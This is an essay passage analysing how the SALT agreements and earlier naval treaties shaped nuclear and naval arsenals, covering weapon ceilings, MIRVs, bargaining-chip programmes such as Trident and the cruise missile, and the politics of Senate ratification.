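Any equal ceiling below the American level of 2,200 launchers would require the Soviet Union, which had 2,500, to give up 300 more than the United States. A ceiling between the two levels would require only Soviet cuts. Since either government can refuse to sign, the agreed ceiling tends to move towards the size of the larger force. Henry Kissinger, who ran the American preparations, expected the Soviet level to be the easiest to negotiate and doubted that Moscow would make a "unilateral" concession. He liked the strategic effects of a 1,500 ceiling, but his panel thought that option needed more work before anyone showed it to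 the Soviets. Two years later the leaders settled on 2,400, which was 200 above the American level and 100 below the Soviet one. In 1975 Luther Carter called this levelling up to symmetry, meaning that the two sides become equal because the smaller force gains the right to grow.

Planned programmes also pushed the ceilings up. In November 1974 the United States had hundreds of missiles with MIRVs in service, while the Soviet Union had tested its own but deployed none. A low ceiling would have forced the United States to dismantle some of its newest weapons, and a freeze at existing levels would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. Both could accept an equal ceiling only if it was high enough for the Soviet programme to catch up and the American programme to finish.

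Hard bargaining could still lower a ceiling, but not by much. The Soviet Union rejected a more ambitious agreement that Jimmy Carter proposed in March 1977, according to testimony in the CIA's *Reflections the SALT Process*. Two years later, it accepted a total 150 below the Vladivostok figure.

Critics sometimes go further and argue that each side treats a ceiling as a target to build up to. The evidence for this is mixed. Papers Past's *U.S. view of Vladivostok* reports that a month after Vladivostok, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General George Brown, indicated that he favoured an American build-up within the new limit. Yet in 1979 the United States still had 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine missiles, the same as in 1972. The Soviet Union had filled its allowance of 950 submarine missiles, but it had been building submarines at full speed before the talks ended, so the allowance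 probably did not prompt the build-up.

### Why perfect compliance can mean very little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about shallow treaties applies to ceilings like these. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 launchers each, and each plans to have 1,200 in five years. If a treaty sets a ceiling of 1,300 for each country, both can carry out their plans and comply fully, and the treaty prevents nothing. Now suppose the ceiling is 900, and one country complies while the other cheats and stops at 950. Despite the violation, the two countries have 550 fewer launchers in total than they would have had without the treaty.

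Downs and colleagues also made an argument about enforcement. Suppose that each launcher a country gives up lowers its own security by one unit and raises its rival's by two. If both countries give up 300, each gains 600 and loses 300, for a net gain of 300. A country that secretly keeps its 300 launchers while its rival complies gains 600. Cheating therefore brings an extra 300, and this incentive grows with every additional launcher the country is required to give up. Under the ceiling of 1,300, neither country gives up anything, so neither has a reason to cheat and the treaty works without penalties. That success is not evidence that a treaty requiring deep cuts would also work without them.

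Their opponents were scholars they called the managerial school, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. These scholars held that governments mostly intend to keep their promises, that breaches usually come from vague wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change course, and that discussing breaches works better than punishing them. Abram Chayes had made a related argument about arms control in 1972. According to Firmage and Henry, he held that a government planning to cheat would meet resistance from its own politicians and officials, and that this was a better safeguard than inspection. Firmage and Henry partly agreed, but pointed out that these people have to find out about the cheating first, which makes satellites indispensable.

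SALT I gave the managerial school an almost perfect example. By early 1976 the Soviet Union was supposed to have dismantled 51 old launchers in exchange for new submarine missiles, but it was late with 41 of them. Its representatives admitted this before the Americans could raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for handling such problems. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to an American request that no more of the submarines begin sea trials until they had. They kept both promises. Downs and colleagues could accept all of this, because the Soviet Union had little temptation to keep 41 obsolete launchers.

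A better reply is that depth misses part of what a ceiling does, because what governments build depends on what they expect from each other. Schelling's two rivals might build without limit because neither knew the other's total. A ceiling far above both forces could have let them stop, since it would have ruled out the surprise each feared. The Federation of American Scientists argued that without SALT's limits, American planners would have had to prepare for everything Soviet factories could produce, and such estimates tend to run high. The benefit is real in principle but hard to find in the SALT record, where each side kept modernizing at full speed with the ceilings in place.

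### What SALT made the Soviet Union give up

*Taunting Pandora* is the most detailed case that the limits did constrain at least one side. Jonathan Rich and John Pike wrote it while working for the Federation of American Scientists, which was campaigning to keep the SALT II limits after they expired in 1985. They argued that hawks had misjudged which side the ceilings favoured. In their view, the Soviet Union was better placed to win a race in numbers because it had open production lines and did not face voters who objected to missiles near their homes.

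Rich and Pike projected Soviet forces to 1995 with and without SALT. Under the limits, warheads on Soviet missiles would rise from about 9,200 to a little less than 11,000. Without them, the Soviet Union could have more than 16,000 on land and almost 8,000 at sea. This difference of some 13,000 warheads doesn't establish that SALT was one of the most effective agreements ever signed, because Rich and Pike described their projection as a high-end illustration of what Moscow could achieve, not what it would probably do. They assumed that the Soviet Union would keep deploying new weapons without retiring old ones, and that Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defence would give it a strong reason to do so. The projection can't be checked against actual Soviet forces in 1995 because the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

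Their evidence about the past is firmer. From 1974 on, the Soviet Union dismantled more than 200 old land-based missiles to make room for new submarine missiles. It later retired ten Yankee-class submarines, which carried 160 missiles. Most of the Yankees still in the fleet dated from after 1970, while American planners expected their own missile submarines to last thirty years. If the Soviet navy had been free to choose, it would probably have kept at least some of the retired submarines, especially since the Soviets tended to keep obsolete weapons.

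The ceiling of 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs also seems to have eventually constrained the Soviet Union, although it allowed 212 more than the country had in 1979. By 1983 the Soviet Union had 818, and it stopped there even though 520 older missiles remained in silos that could have taken new ones. A critic can answer that Soviet negotiators may have held out for 820 because their planners wanted about that many. Stopping just below the ceiling is consistent with both explanations. The 520 remaining silos make it more likely that the ceiling held deployment down, but only Soviet planning documents from before 1979 could settle the question.

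SALT II also began to constrain American forces only years after it was signed. A seventh Trident submarine, due in September 1985, would have taken the United States over the limit of 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, and without offsetting retirements the excess would have reached about 160 by the early 1990s. Keeping to the limit meant retiring 12 Poseidon submarines early. A ceiling set well above both sides' forces at signing can therefore still require cuts six years later, if it remains in effect.

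Rich and Pike also credited SALT with the removal of 308 heavy SS-9 missiles and 510 of the lighter SS-11s. These are the largest numbers in their account but the least impressive, because the Soviet Union removed the old missiles to make room for their successors in the same silos. The ban on new silos did limit the total, since without it the Soviet Union might have kept both generations. But the Soviet Union installed a missile of a type with MIRVs in all 818 silos.

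## Competition moved into what the agreements did not count

Those 818 silos are an example of redirection, the second of the critics' claims. SALT I froze the number of silos but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry or how accurate they could be, and the number of warheads grew. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, realized this only in 1978, when he went to Geneva to prepare for the Senate's review of SALT II. He had served under four presidents and heard reports on the talks at the cabinet table, but they were always reports of progress. In a November 1979 essay, he pointed out that a launcher on land is just a hole in the ground, while warheads kill people.

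Nobody disputes that growth. The dispute is over whether SALT merely failed to stop it or pushed the two sides towards it.

### Two counts of the same warheads

Between 1967 and 1981, the Department of Defense regularly gave Congress figures for US and Soviet strategic warheads. Norris, Arkin and Cochran reprinted these figures in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987* beside their own count, made for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

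| Defense Department date | US | Soviet | NRDC date | US | Soviet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 | end of 1970 | 4,960 | 2,216 |
| November 1971 | 4,700 | 2,100 | end of 1971 | 6,064 | 2,441 |
| mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | end of 1972 | 7,601 | 2,573 |
| mid-1973 | 6,784 | 2,200 | end of 1973 | 8,885 | 2,711 |
| mid-1974 | 7,650 | 2,500 | end of 1974 | 9,324 | 2,795 |
| mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 | end of 1975 | 9,828 | 3,217 |
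| mid-1976 | 8,900 | 3,500 | end of 1976 | 10,436 | 3,477 |
| January 1978 | 9,000 | over 4,000 | end of 1977 | 10,580 | 4,242 |
| January 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 | end of 1978 | 10,832 | 5,516 |
| January 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 | end of 1979 | 10,800 | 6,571 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 | end of 1980 | 10,608 | 7,480 |

By the department's figures, the American total grew by 58 percent between mid-1972 and January 1981, and the Soviet total almost tripled. By NRDC's figures, which run from the end of 1972 to the end of 1980, the American total grew by 40 percent and the Soviet total also almost tripled.

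The Soviet columns are fairly close, but the American ones differ by more than 1,000 in most years, largely because of bombers. NRDC assumed that each bomber on alert carried about 22 weapons on average and allowed for reserve bombs that crews would load for a second trip. Norris and colleagues suspected that the department kept its public figure low to avoid revealing its war plans. Nobody in Washington knew exactly how many warheads Soviet missiles with MIRVs carried, so NRDC generally assumed a full load. When Norris and Cochran (1997) rechecked the figures in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, their Soviet totals for 1972 and 1980 changed by less than 1 percent.

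The choice of starting date matters more than any of this. NRDC's American total rose by more than 1,500 during 1972, the year of the signing. It grew by 75 percent from the end of 1971 to 1980, but by 40 percent if the count starts at the end of 1972.

Bombers also hide the effect of MIRVs, since they had always carried several weapons each and SALT I did not cover them. With bombers left out, NRDC's figures look like this:

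| End of year | US missile launchers | Warheads on them | Per launcher | Soviet missile launchers | Warheads on them | Per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1.0 | 1,274 | 1,247 | 1.0 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2.4 | 2,050 | 2,005 | 1.0 |
| 1976 | 1,710 | 6,832 | 4.0 | 2,388 | 2,909 | 1.2 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 4.3 | 2,388 | 6,912 | 2.9 |

The Soviet Union had exactly as many missile launchers in 1980 as in 1976, but more than twice as many warheads on them. With bombers included, the American ratio of warheads to launchers rose from 3.5 in 1972 to 5.2 in 1980, and the Soviet ratio rose from 1.2 to 2.9.

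Accuracy improved too. Specialists measure it by the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet archives to put that radius at 650 to 700 metres for the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs, and at 350 to 430 metres for the improved versions that entered service from 1979. Against a hardened silo, halving the radius helps about as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. The Department of Defense's official history describes the combination of big missiles, better accuracy and MIRVs as an emerging threat to the American Minuteman force. Podvig thinks the Americans exaggerated the threat. Their intelligence agencies estimated the improved missiles' radius at 220 to 280 metres, which Soviet ICBMs did not achieve until 1988.

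### How MIRVs stayed out of the agreement

The United States developed MIRVs first. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), Lyndon Johnson authorized the programme in January 1965. One reason was to hedge against a Soviet missile defence, since enough warheads can overwhelm a fixed number of interceptors. The first flight test was on 16 August 1968.

Any ban on MIRVs had to come early, because satellites and radar could probably detect flight tests, but once a tested missile was in its silo, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads it had. In January 1967 State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new weapons, which would have covered MIRVs. In 1969 Gerard Smith pressed Nixon to halt the competition where it stood, and warned that leaving some weapons free would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Smith, who went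 on to lead the American delegation at SALT, had therefore made the redirection critique before the agreement existed.

Nixon and Kissinger liked the competition the Interim Agreement still allowed. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he thought the United States had a significant advantage.

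Negotiators did discuss limits on MIRVs. According to the *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, which White House officials used in May 1972 to prepare their defence of the agreements, the Americans wanted to restrict testing and deployment. The Soviets wanted to restrict production and deployment, but refused the on-site inspections that their proposal would have required. The American proposal would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind, because it had not yet tested a MIRV. The Soviet proposal allowed testing, so it would have given Soviet engineers time to catch up while the Americans could build no MIRVs.

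According to the notes, the United States had "no ongoing program but MIRV", which the agreement did not affect. As a selling point, the officials wrote that Washington was in effect "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own programs".

The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* from March 1973 record Nixon asking whether SALT I was keeping the United States from doing anything it should be doing. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered no. James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, said the agreement had slowed the expansion of Soviet forces. Kissinger summed up the bargain as Soviet quantity in return for American quality, and worried about what would happen when the Soviet Union put MIRVs on its larger missiles. Schlesinger expected this to take at least two and a half years from the first test,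 but the Soviets tested in 1973 and began deployment in 1974.

### Did the freeze push anyone towards MIRVs?

A limit on launchers pushes a government towards warheads only if the government would otherwise have built more launchers, and only if it then builds more warheads than it had planned. (The same would go for a cap on AI training compute and the work that developers put into better algorithms.)

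The United States had no plans to add launchers during the freeze, and its MIRV programme was well under way. The first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, went on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine with Poseidon missiles deployed in March 1971. The briefing notes predicted that the Minuteman force would grow from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100. By NRDC's figures, the force reached 2,090 warheads in 1975 and stayed there for the rest of the decade.

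According to the notes, the United States could have added nearly 1,000 more warheads by putting MIRVs on the remaining Minuteman missiles. If the freeze had been pushing American planners to add warheads, this would have been an obvious way to do it, but they left 450 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each.

Growth in the number of warheads on American missiles slowed from about 1,060 a year in 1971 and 1972 to about 700 a year over the next four years. Moynihan suggested that limits speed up an arms race. When the *New York Times* praised SALT II for confining the arms race to "specified channels", he remarked that a flow speeds up when it is forced into a narrower channel.

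Leaving MIRVs out of SALT I still mattered, because well over half of the growth in American missile warheads came after the signing. A ban on further MIRVs in May 1972 would have prevented most of the growth. Kieninger goes further and argues that SALT I spurred the arms race. He shows convincingly that Nixon and Kissinger passed up a chance to stop MIRVs, and so failed to stop the race, but he has much less evidence that the American programme would have been smaller without an agreement.

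The Soviet case is harder to judge, because the Soviet Union was building silos and submarines quickly in 1972 and might have built more without the agreement. By NRDC's figures, its land-based launchers increased by at least 144 every year from 1967 to 1971, and by no more than 40 in any year after that. Its warheads increased by about 215 a year from 1973 to 1975, and by about 850 a year from 1976 to 1980. Moynihan quotes an arms control expert who joked that a man from Mars, looking at a chart of the Soviet build-up, could not pick out the year of the agreement. A chart of land-based launchers would show a clear slowdown around that year, but on a chart of warheads the most visible change would probably come in 1975 or later, when MIRVs arrived in large numbers.

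But according to Podvig, the Soviet Union began developing its first three missiles with MIRVs in 1969 and 1970, before the signing. After a bitter internal debate known as the "small civil war", planners aimed for 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based missiles by the early 1980s. NRDC counted 6,270 at the end of 1983 and 6,420 in 1986. Both counts fall within the planned range, which suggests that the freeze didn't raise the Soviet target. However, the debate lasted into the early 1970s, so the planners may have expected a freeze on launchers and allowed for it.

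The same documents bear on whether SALT II's limit of 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs held the Soviet Union back. If 818 such missiles, together with the older ones, were enough to meet a target set a decade earlier, Soviet planners may have stopped there because they had what they wanted. Podvig thinks the cost of converting silos was apparently the main limit on deployment.

The size of Soviet missiles is the best candidate for a change caused by the freeze on new silos. A country that can't dig new silos has a reason to put the largest possible missile in each existing one. American negotiators tried to stop the Soviets from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the Soviets got around this by fitting the SS-19, much larger than the SS-11 it replaced, into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. Yet even the SS-19 dates from 1970, before the freeze, so the freeze may have made it more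 attractive but was not the reason Soviet engineers designed it.

### The treaty cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, fifty years earlier, is a clearer case of an agreement pushing competition into what it did not count. It capped the battleship fleets of the leading naval powers but not the number of smaller warships, provided that each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and had guns of no more than 8 inches. Negotiators set these limits partly to accommodate some large British cruisers with 7.5-inch guns, and few existing cruisers came near the limits.

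Navies soon designed big cruisers to the permitted maximum. The US Congress authorized eight in 1924 and 15 more in 1929, and Britain and Japan were building them too. The competition worried governments enough that they met again, in London, in 1930 and limited the number of these cruisers as well, to 18 for the United States, 15 for the British Empire and 12 for Japan.

Here the treaty did block something that governments were building. The United States alone broke up eleven unfinished battleships and battlecruisers. The ships that navies built instead also took their size and guns from the treaty, which makes it hard to believe that they would have looked the same without it. (Cruisers were already getting bigger before 1922, so some of the building would have happened anyway.)

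Yet the redirected competition was smaller than the one it replaced. An agreement can push rivals into a new kind of weapon and still leave them building less than they would have without it. The London treaty allowed the three navies a combined 435,200 tons of these cruisers, about the weight of twelve new battleships at the Washington limit of 35,000 tons each. Most of the eleven American ships would have been heavier than that limit.

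### Numbers and character

In his 1985 essay *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?*, Schelling traced the haggling over numbers to a change after 1972. Until then, he argued, people who worked on arms control had cared mainly about the character of weapons, above all whether they tempted anyone to strike first. The ABM Treaty was the high point of this approach. Afterwards the aim became lower numbers in each category of weapon, and both the left and the right in the United States came to judge agreements by those numbers.

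By this standard, the Interim Agreement counted launchers but left out what mattered most, the number of warheads on each missile. Limits by category can also block improvements, such as replacing a few dangerous missiles with a larger number of small, survivable ones.

Schelling was right about what the agreements counted, but ignorance doesn't explain the choice. In the March 1973 meeting Kissinger told Nixon that instability depended on accurate MIRVs, not on launchers, and that once both sides had them, reductions might make matters worse. Governments counted launchers because they could, whereas a weapon's character is often hard to see from a satellite. MIRVs were easiest to control before the flight tests were finished, but that was when the side that was ahead had the least interest in stopping. SALT II eventually limited the number of warheads on each type of land-based missile with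 MIRVs, nine years after the first Minuteman III went on alert.

### Was there a race to redirect?

In his 1974 essay *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Albert Wohlstetter argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals but were not in a race, because American spending on strategic forces had been falling for years. By his calculation, which Moynihan cites, that spending had peaked in fiscal 1952, after adjusting for inflation. He also found that the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s had mostly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. This contradicted the usual account, in which American planners exaggerated the Soviet threat, built too much in response, and so provoked the Soviets to build more.

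Paul Warnke, later Jimmy Carter's chief arms negotiator, answered in 1975 with an essay, *Apes on a Treadmill*, that described the superpowers as imitating each other without getting anywhere. Moynihan dismissed the image, remarking that in the early 1960s American strategists had hoped above all that the Soviets would start to imitate them.

One better answer to Wohlstetter is that spending and launchers are poor measures of a competition in warheads. MIRVs were popular because they added warheads cheaply, and the American total doubled between 1967 and 1978, by the Defense Department's count. The MIRV programme was also partly a response to the Soviets, since it was meant to defeat a large missile defence that they were expected to build but never did. The forecasting errors also soon went the other way. In 1974 American intelligence projected between about 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet ICBM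 warheads by the mid-1980s, and even the low figure was too high.

Still, part of his challenge holds up. Podvig concludes that the Soviet build-up was driven mainly by the inertia of the country's military industry, which chose three new missiles at once largely to satisfy its design bureaus. Such programmes respond only weakly to what a rival does, and probably just as weakly to gaps in a treaty. This weakens the claim that SALT pushed the Soviet Union into MIRVs. It also weakens the case for SALT, since an agreement that left these programmes alone could hardly have stopped them.

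Moynihan admitted that the number of warheads might have grown even faster without the agreements. He thought the talks did contribute to the buildup, but through domestic politics. Suppose a president signed an agreement accepting a Soviet fleet in the Caribbean. He could not then tell his own admirals that they didn't need more ships, because he would seem to care more about the Soviet navy than his own. A president who had objected to the fleet could still turn the admirals down.

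## Weapons bought to win talks and votes

Nixon was a real example of the president Moynihan described. On 6 June 1972, less than two weeks after the signing of SALT I, his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to fund a new missile submarine and other offensive weapons. Nixon discussed this with Kissinger and his Secretary of State, William Rogers, in a taped conversation. In the State Department's transcript, *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*, Nixon favours the submarine and the new B-1 bomber but calls Laird "too belligerent, too threatening". Rogers feared that Henry Jackson would hold up the vote until he had seen the defence budget. They agreed to tell senators that the agreements and the weapons should each be judged on their own merits.

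According to an early critique of SALT I, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), conditions like Laird's were an admission that the agreements were unsatisfactory by themselves. Negotiations can also add weapons if a government buys them as bargaining chips and never trades them away.

### Why chips are hard to trade

Nixon thought SALT I had shown why a country needs bargaining chips. He told Republican leaders that the United States hadn't had "any cards to play with" on offensive weapons, because Congress would never have paid for a crash programme to catch up with Soviet numbers. The obvious remedy was to start new weapons programmes before the next round of talks.

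A weapons programme works as a bargaining chip only if the other side believes the weapon will be built unless there is a deal. To create that belief, a government has to spend money on the programme, sign contracts and send officials to testify that the country needs it. Each step also creates people who want to keep the programme. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* notes a similar tension in accounts of Safeguard, the American ABM system, which analysts have described both as proof of American commitment and as something to trade away. In the 1980s some supporters of Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, ruled out a trade. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* argued that no conceivable Soviet offer of cuts could justify giving it up.

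Supporters of a weapon proposed as a bargaining chip can still argue for it if the talks fail. According to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, the Nixon administration wanted new weapons as bargaining chips to get SALT II moving, and argued that they might be even more necessary if the talks failed. Its budget request included $500 million for the B-1 and $125 million for cruise missiles. By 1977 the practice was familiar enough to be the subject of a journal article, Bresler and Gray's *The bargaining chip and SALT*. More recently, *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper, 2025) argues for using bargaining chips with Russia and China.

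### Trident

The Trident submarine was quieter than the Polaris and Poseidon boats it would replace, and carried more missiles with a much longer range. The navy planned to build ten, at a projected $1.3 billion each. The Defense Department's *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine* recounts that a 1972 attempt in the Senate Armed Services Committee to cut the programme's funding failed by one vote. For fiscal 1974 the Pentagon asked for $1.7 billion, so that the first submarine could enter service in 1978.

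Thomas McIntyre, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, asked why the navy couldn't put the new missile in its old submarines for much less money. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the navy, conceded that this would give the submarines four and a half times more water to hide in. But he said that it would add no missiles, and that only new hulls and additional missiles would put pressure on the Soviets in SALT II. Stability theorists value missile submarines mainly because they can hide, and Zumwalt accepted that the cheaper option would help with that, but he defended the expensive one partly by its effect on the talks.

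McIntyre's subcommittee voted to cut $885 million, which would have delayed the first submarine by two years. He argued that a delayed submarine would still be a bargaining chip. The full committee backed him by 8 votes to 7, then reversed itself two days later, after Zumwalt telephoned Barry Goldwater, who was on a fishing trip, and found that the senator's proxy had voted against his wishes. On 27 September 1973 the full Senate rejected the cut by 49 to 47.

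The votes were so close that the bargaining-chip argument may have decided them, but Trident's supporters had other arguments too. Jackson warned that the American deterrent might prove inadequate in the 1980s, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear reactor programme, pointed to the growing Soviet fleet. Even Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, had doubts about the cost, but he thought it was too late to turn against a submarine that had become a symbol of American strength.

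In July 1974 the Soviet Union did propose stopping both Trident and the B-1, according to Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*. It also wanted to keep its lead in the number of missiles and to count American aircraft based around Europe, so Washington had good reason to refuse the package. Four months later the Vladivostok accord left both weapons unrestricted. Despite the funding that Zumwalt saved, the first Trident submarine entered service in 1981, a year later than the date expected under McIntyre's cut.

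### The strategic cruise missile

The critics have a better case with the cruise missile. Huisken recounts that new American strategic weapons usually followed a long debate about the need for them, but the Pentagon proposed this one within a month of the signing of SALT I. Laird wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its build-up. John Foster, his director of research, worried that Soviet defences might become able to shoot down ballistic missile warheads. Huisken found neither reason convincing.

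He did find clear evidence that officials wanted a bargaining chip. The Soviet navy already had cruise missiles, and Moscow had apparently refused to discuss them in SALT I. American officials concluded that Moscow would have little reason to change its mind until the United States had cruise missiles too.

As far as the public record shows, cruise missiles did not come up in the talks again until October 1974. By early 1975 Soviet officials were deeply worried about them, which finally made the missiles valuable as a bargaining chip. But Americans and their allies were also discovering how good the missile was. It was about 20 feet long and looked roughly the size of a seagull on radar. It navigated by comparing the ground below with maps in its computer, and engineers expected it to land within 300 feet of its target. NATO officials began to see it as a cheap way to make up for weaknesses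 in Europe's defences. As their interest grew, American negotiators could offer fewer concessions on it.

In December 1974 a Pentagon review considered cancelling the air force's short-range cruise missile and replacing it with a version of the navy's longer-range one. It kept both, mainly because the missiles had to fit into different spaces, but also because two visible programmes would be useful in the SALT negotiations. This is fairly direct evidence that the talks helped save the air force's missile from cancellation, though the engineering reason might have been enough on its own.

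The United States did eventually bargain away part of its cruise missile programme. SALT II counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles against one of its ceilings, and a two-year protocol barred the deployment of ground-launched and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. The INF Treaty of 1987 then abolished the ground-launched version, together with the SS-20, the Soviet missile that many NATO officials had wanted it to counter. Defenders of bargaining chips can fairly count this as a success, although it came 15 years after the programme began. The air-launched version entered service on B-52 bombers in 1980, when the Soviet Union was already testing its own air-launched cruise missile.

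### The price of a Senate vote

Since 34 senators can block a treaty, a president who is short of votes may have to make concessions to win the last few. *The Ratification Premium*, a political science study, argues that dovish presidents have to concede more. When a known hawk signs an agreement, doubtful senators can take his signature as evidence that the agreement is sound. A dove's signature reassures them less, because he might have signed a worse agreement. He therefore has to offer influential senators and officials something else, usually more military effort in areas that the treaty doesn't cover.

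*The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the U.S., 1970-80* (Pry and Hostyn, 2010) contrasts Nixon's SALT I with Carter's SALT II. Nixon used arms control to persuade a Congress suspicious of new weapons to accept them, whereas Carter used new weapons to win support from a Congress that was losing faith in arms control.

Carter also faced senators who thought the Pentagon had been cheated after SALT I. *The SALT Syndrome*, a 1979 campaign film that television stations showed more than 500 times, features the admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs in 1972. In the extract transcribed in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), he says he supported SALT I because of Nixon's firm commitment to modernize American forces. Another speaker complains that every programme promised in return had since been "either canceled, delayed, or stretched out".

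The largest weapon in Carter's offer was the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads accurate enough to destroy silos. In 1976 Congress had refused to put it in silos, where Soviet missiles could hit it. In 1979 Carter persuaded Congress to authorize a mobile version that would move among protected shelters. His Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, told sceptics that SALT II, together with the MX, Trident and air-launched cruise missiles, would preserve the balance. Senators also wanted more defence spending. Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, asked for it to grow by 5 percent a year after inflation, rather than the 3 percent Carter had promised NATO. In December 1979 Carter proposed a five-year plan that came close to Nunn's figure.

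The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later that month ended any hope of a vote, so Carter had made most of the concessions and got no treaty. The MX went ahead anyway. Reagan cut the planned force from 200 missiles to 100, Congress cut it to 50, and deployment began in 1986. If the MX had been only a concession to win support for SALT II, it would probably have been cancelled when the treaty failed. That it wasn't suggests it had enough backers of its own, who were worried about the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Even so, Carter had wanted to reduce the danger of a first strike and ended up promoting a missile that would make one more tempting, at least if it was based in silos. All 50 missiles were eventually based in silos.

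Barack Obama's bargain over New START worked better for him. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and the Senate approved it on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). To win Republican support, the administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and more than $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over the ten years to 2034. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier promises, because by the later decade the United States was building replacements for most of its nuclear forces, not just planning them.

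Much of this spending would probably have happened without the treaty. The 18 Trident submarines entered service between 1981 and 1997, and any government that wanted to keep missile submarines would eventually have had to replace them. The bargain may have affected how soon the work began and how hard it was for Democrats to oppose it. The modernization has continued since New START expired.

### The weapons Congress held back

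Kissinger thought arms control had the opposite effect on American forces. In a passage of his memoirs printed in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, he complained that every new weapon met objections. Opponents said that it was unnecessary because the United States already had more than enough, that the Soviets would respond, that it threatened the SALT negotiations, or that it might get in the way of something better. He listed the B-70 bomber, the ABM, the B-1, the MX and the Trident II missile as programmes the country had cancelled or delayed.

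Pry and Hostyn largely agree. They argue that arms control theory, as members of Congress understood it, did at least as much as presidential directives to shape American forces in the 1970s. From 1975 Congress required the government to report on the arms control effects of new weapons, and in 1979 it withheld money for a tactical nuclear missile because the navy had not included such a report with its request.

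Their argument is strongest for accurate missiles. In September 1972 the Senate passed a resolution against developing weapons for a first-strike advantage. Congress then refused for three years running to fund development of the Trident II, a missile designed to be able to destroy silos, and it did not enter service until 1990. The navy itself caused part of that delay. Rear Admiral Levering Smith, who ran its missile programme, told Schlesinger that very accurate submarine missiles would look like first-strike weapons to the Soviets. His reasoning followed Schelling's theory, although no treaty required the navy to apply it.

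Kissinger's other examples are less convincing. The B-70 was cancelled in the early 1960s, years before SALT. The B-1's biggest problem was its price, which rose from about $20 million an aircraft in 1968 to $94 million in 1976. The MX's critics in Congress had arms control objections to it, but the worry that Soviet missiles could destroy it in its silos was also a military one.

The talks could also protect a weapon from Congress. In June 1974 McIntyre tried to stop work on a more powerful warhead and better guidance for Minuteman missiles until the president certified that SALT II had failed to control MIRVs. John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, replied that Congress must not restrict the president in the negotiations, and the Senate rejected McIntyre's proposal 49 to 37. Donald Rumsfeld, Schlesinger's successor, later postponed production of the same warhead and told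 Congress that this showed American restraint in SALT. In private he admitted he wanted to avoid a fight before the 1976 election. Production began that December, and by the end of the decade the warhead was on 300 missiles.

Of these weapons, only the cruise missile plausibly began because of the talks, and improvements in guidance would probably have led someone to propose one before long anyway. Trident, the B-1 and the MX all had strong support within the armed forces, and the talks mattered mostly in close votes and in the timing of decisions. Arms control ideas slowed some programmes more than the talks sped up others. The critics are right that governments used negotiations to get weapons funded, but these cases don't show that the American arsenal as a whole became larger as a result.

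Bargaining chips were also an unreliable way to get concessions. In June 1977 Carter cancelled the B-1 because he thought B-52s with cruise missiles could do the job for less. The Soviet Union had asked for an end to the programme three years earlier, and got it without giving anything in return.

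## How agreements made arsenals look legitimate

Most governments had no say over American weapons programs such as Trident and the B-1, and they dealt with SALT mainly at the United Nations. Many of their diplomats complained there that it was turning the enormous American and Soviet arsenals into an accepted part of international life. Critics often combine this claim about legitimacy with the claim that agreements reduced the pressure for disarmament, but the two are separate. People may stop worrying about nuclear weapons without approving of them, and diplomats may keep protesting long after the public has lost interest.

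### An eleventh commandment for some

In 1966, before SALT began, Sweden's chief disarmament negotiator, Alva Myrdal, questioned why a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons should bind only the countries that had none. If there was to be an eleventh commandment against carrying nuclear weapons, she asked, "why should it only be valid for some?" According to the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, she wanted instead to combine the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with bans on all nuclear tests and on producing fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs need. Countries without the bomb would give up the option of building one, and the superpowers would give up the means of improving and enlarging their arsenals.

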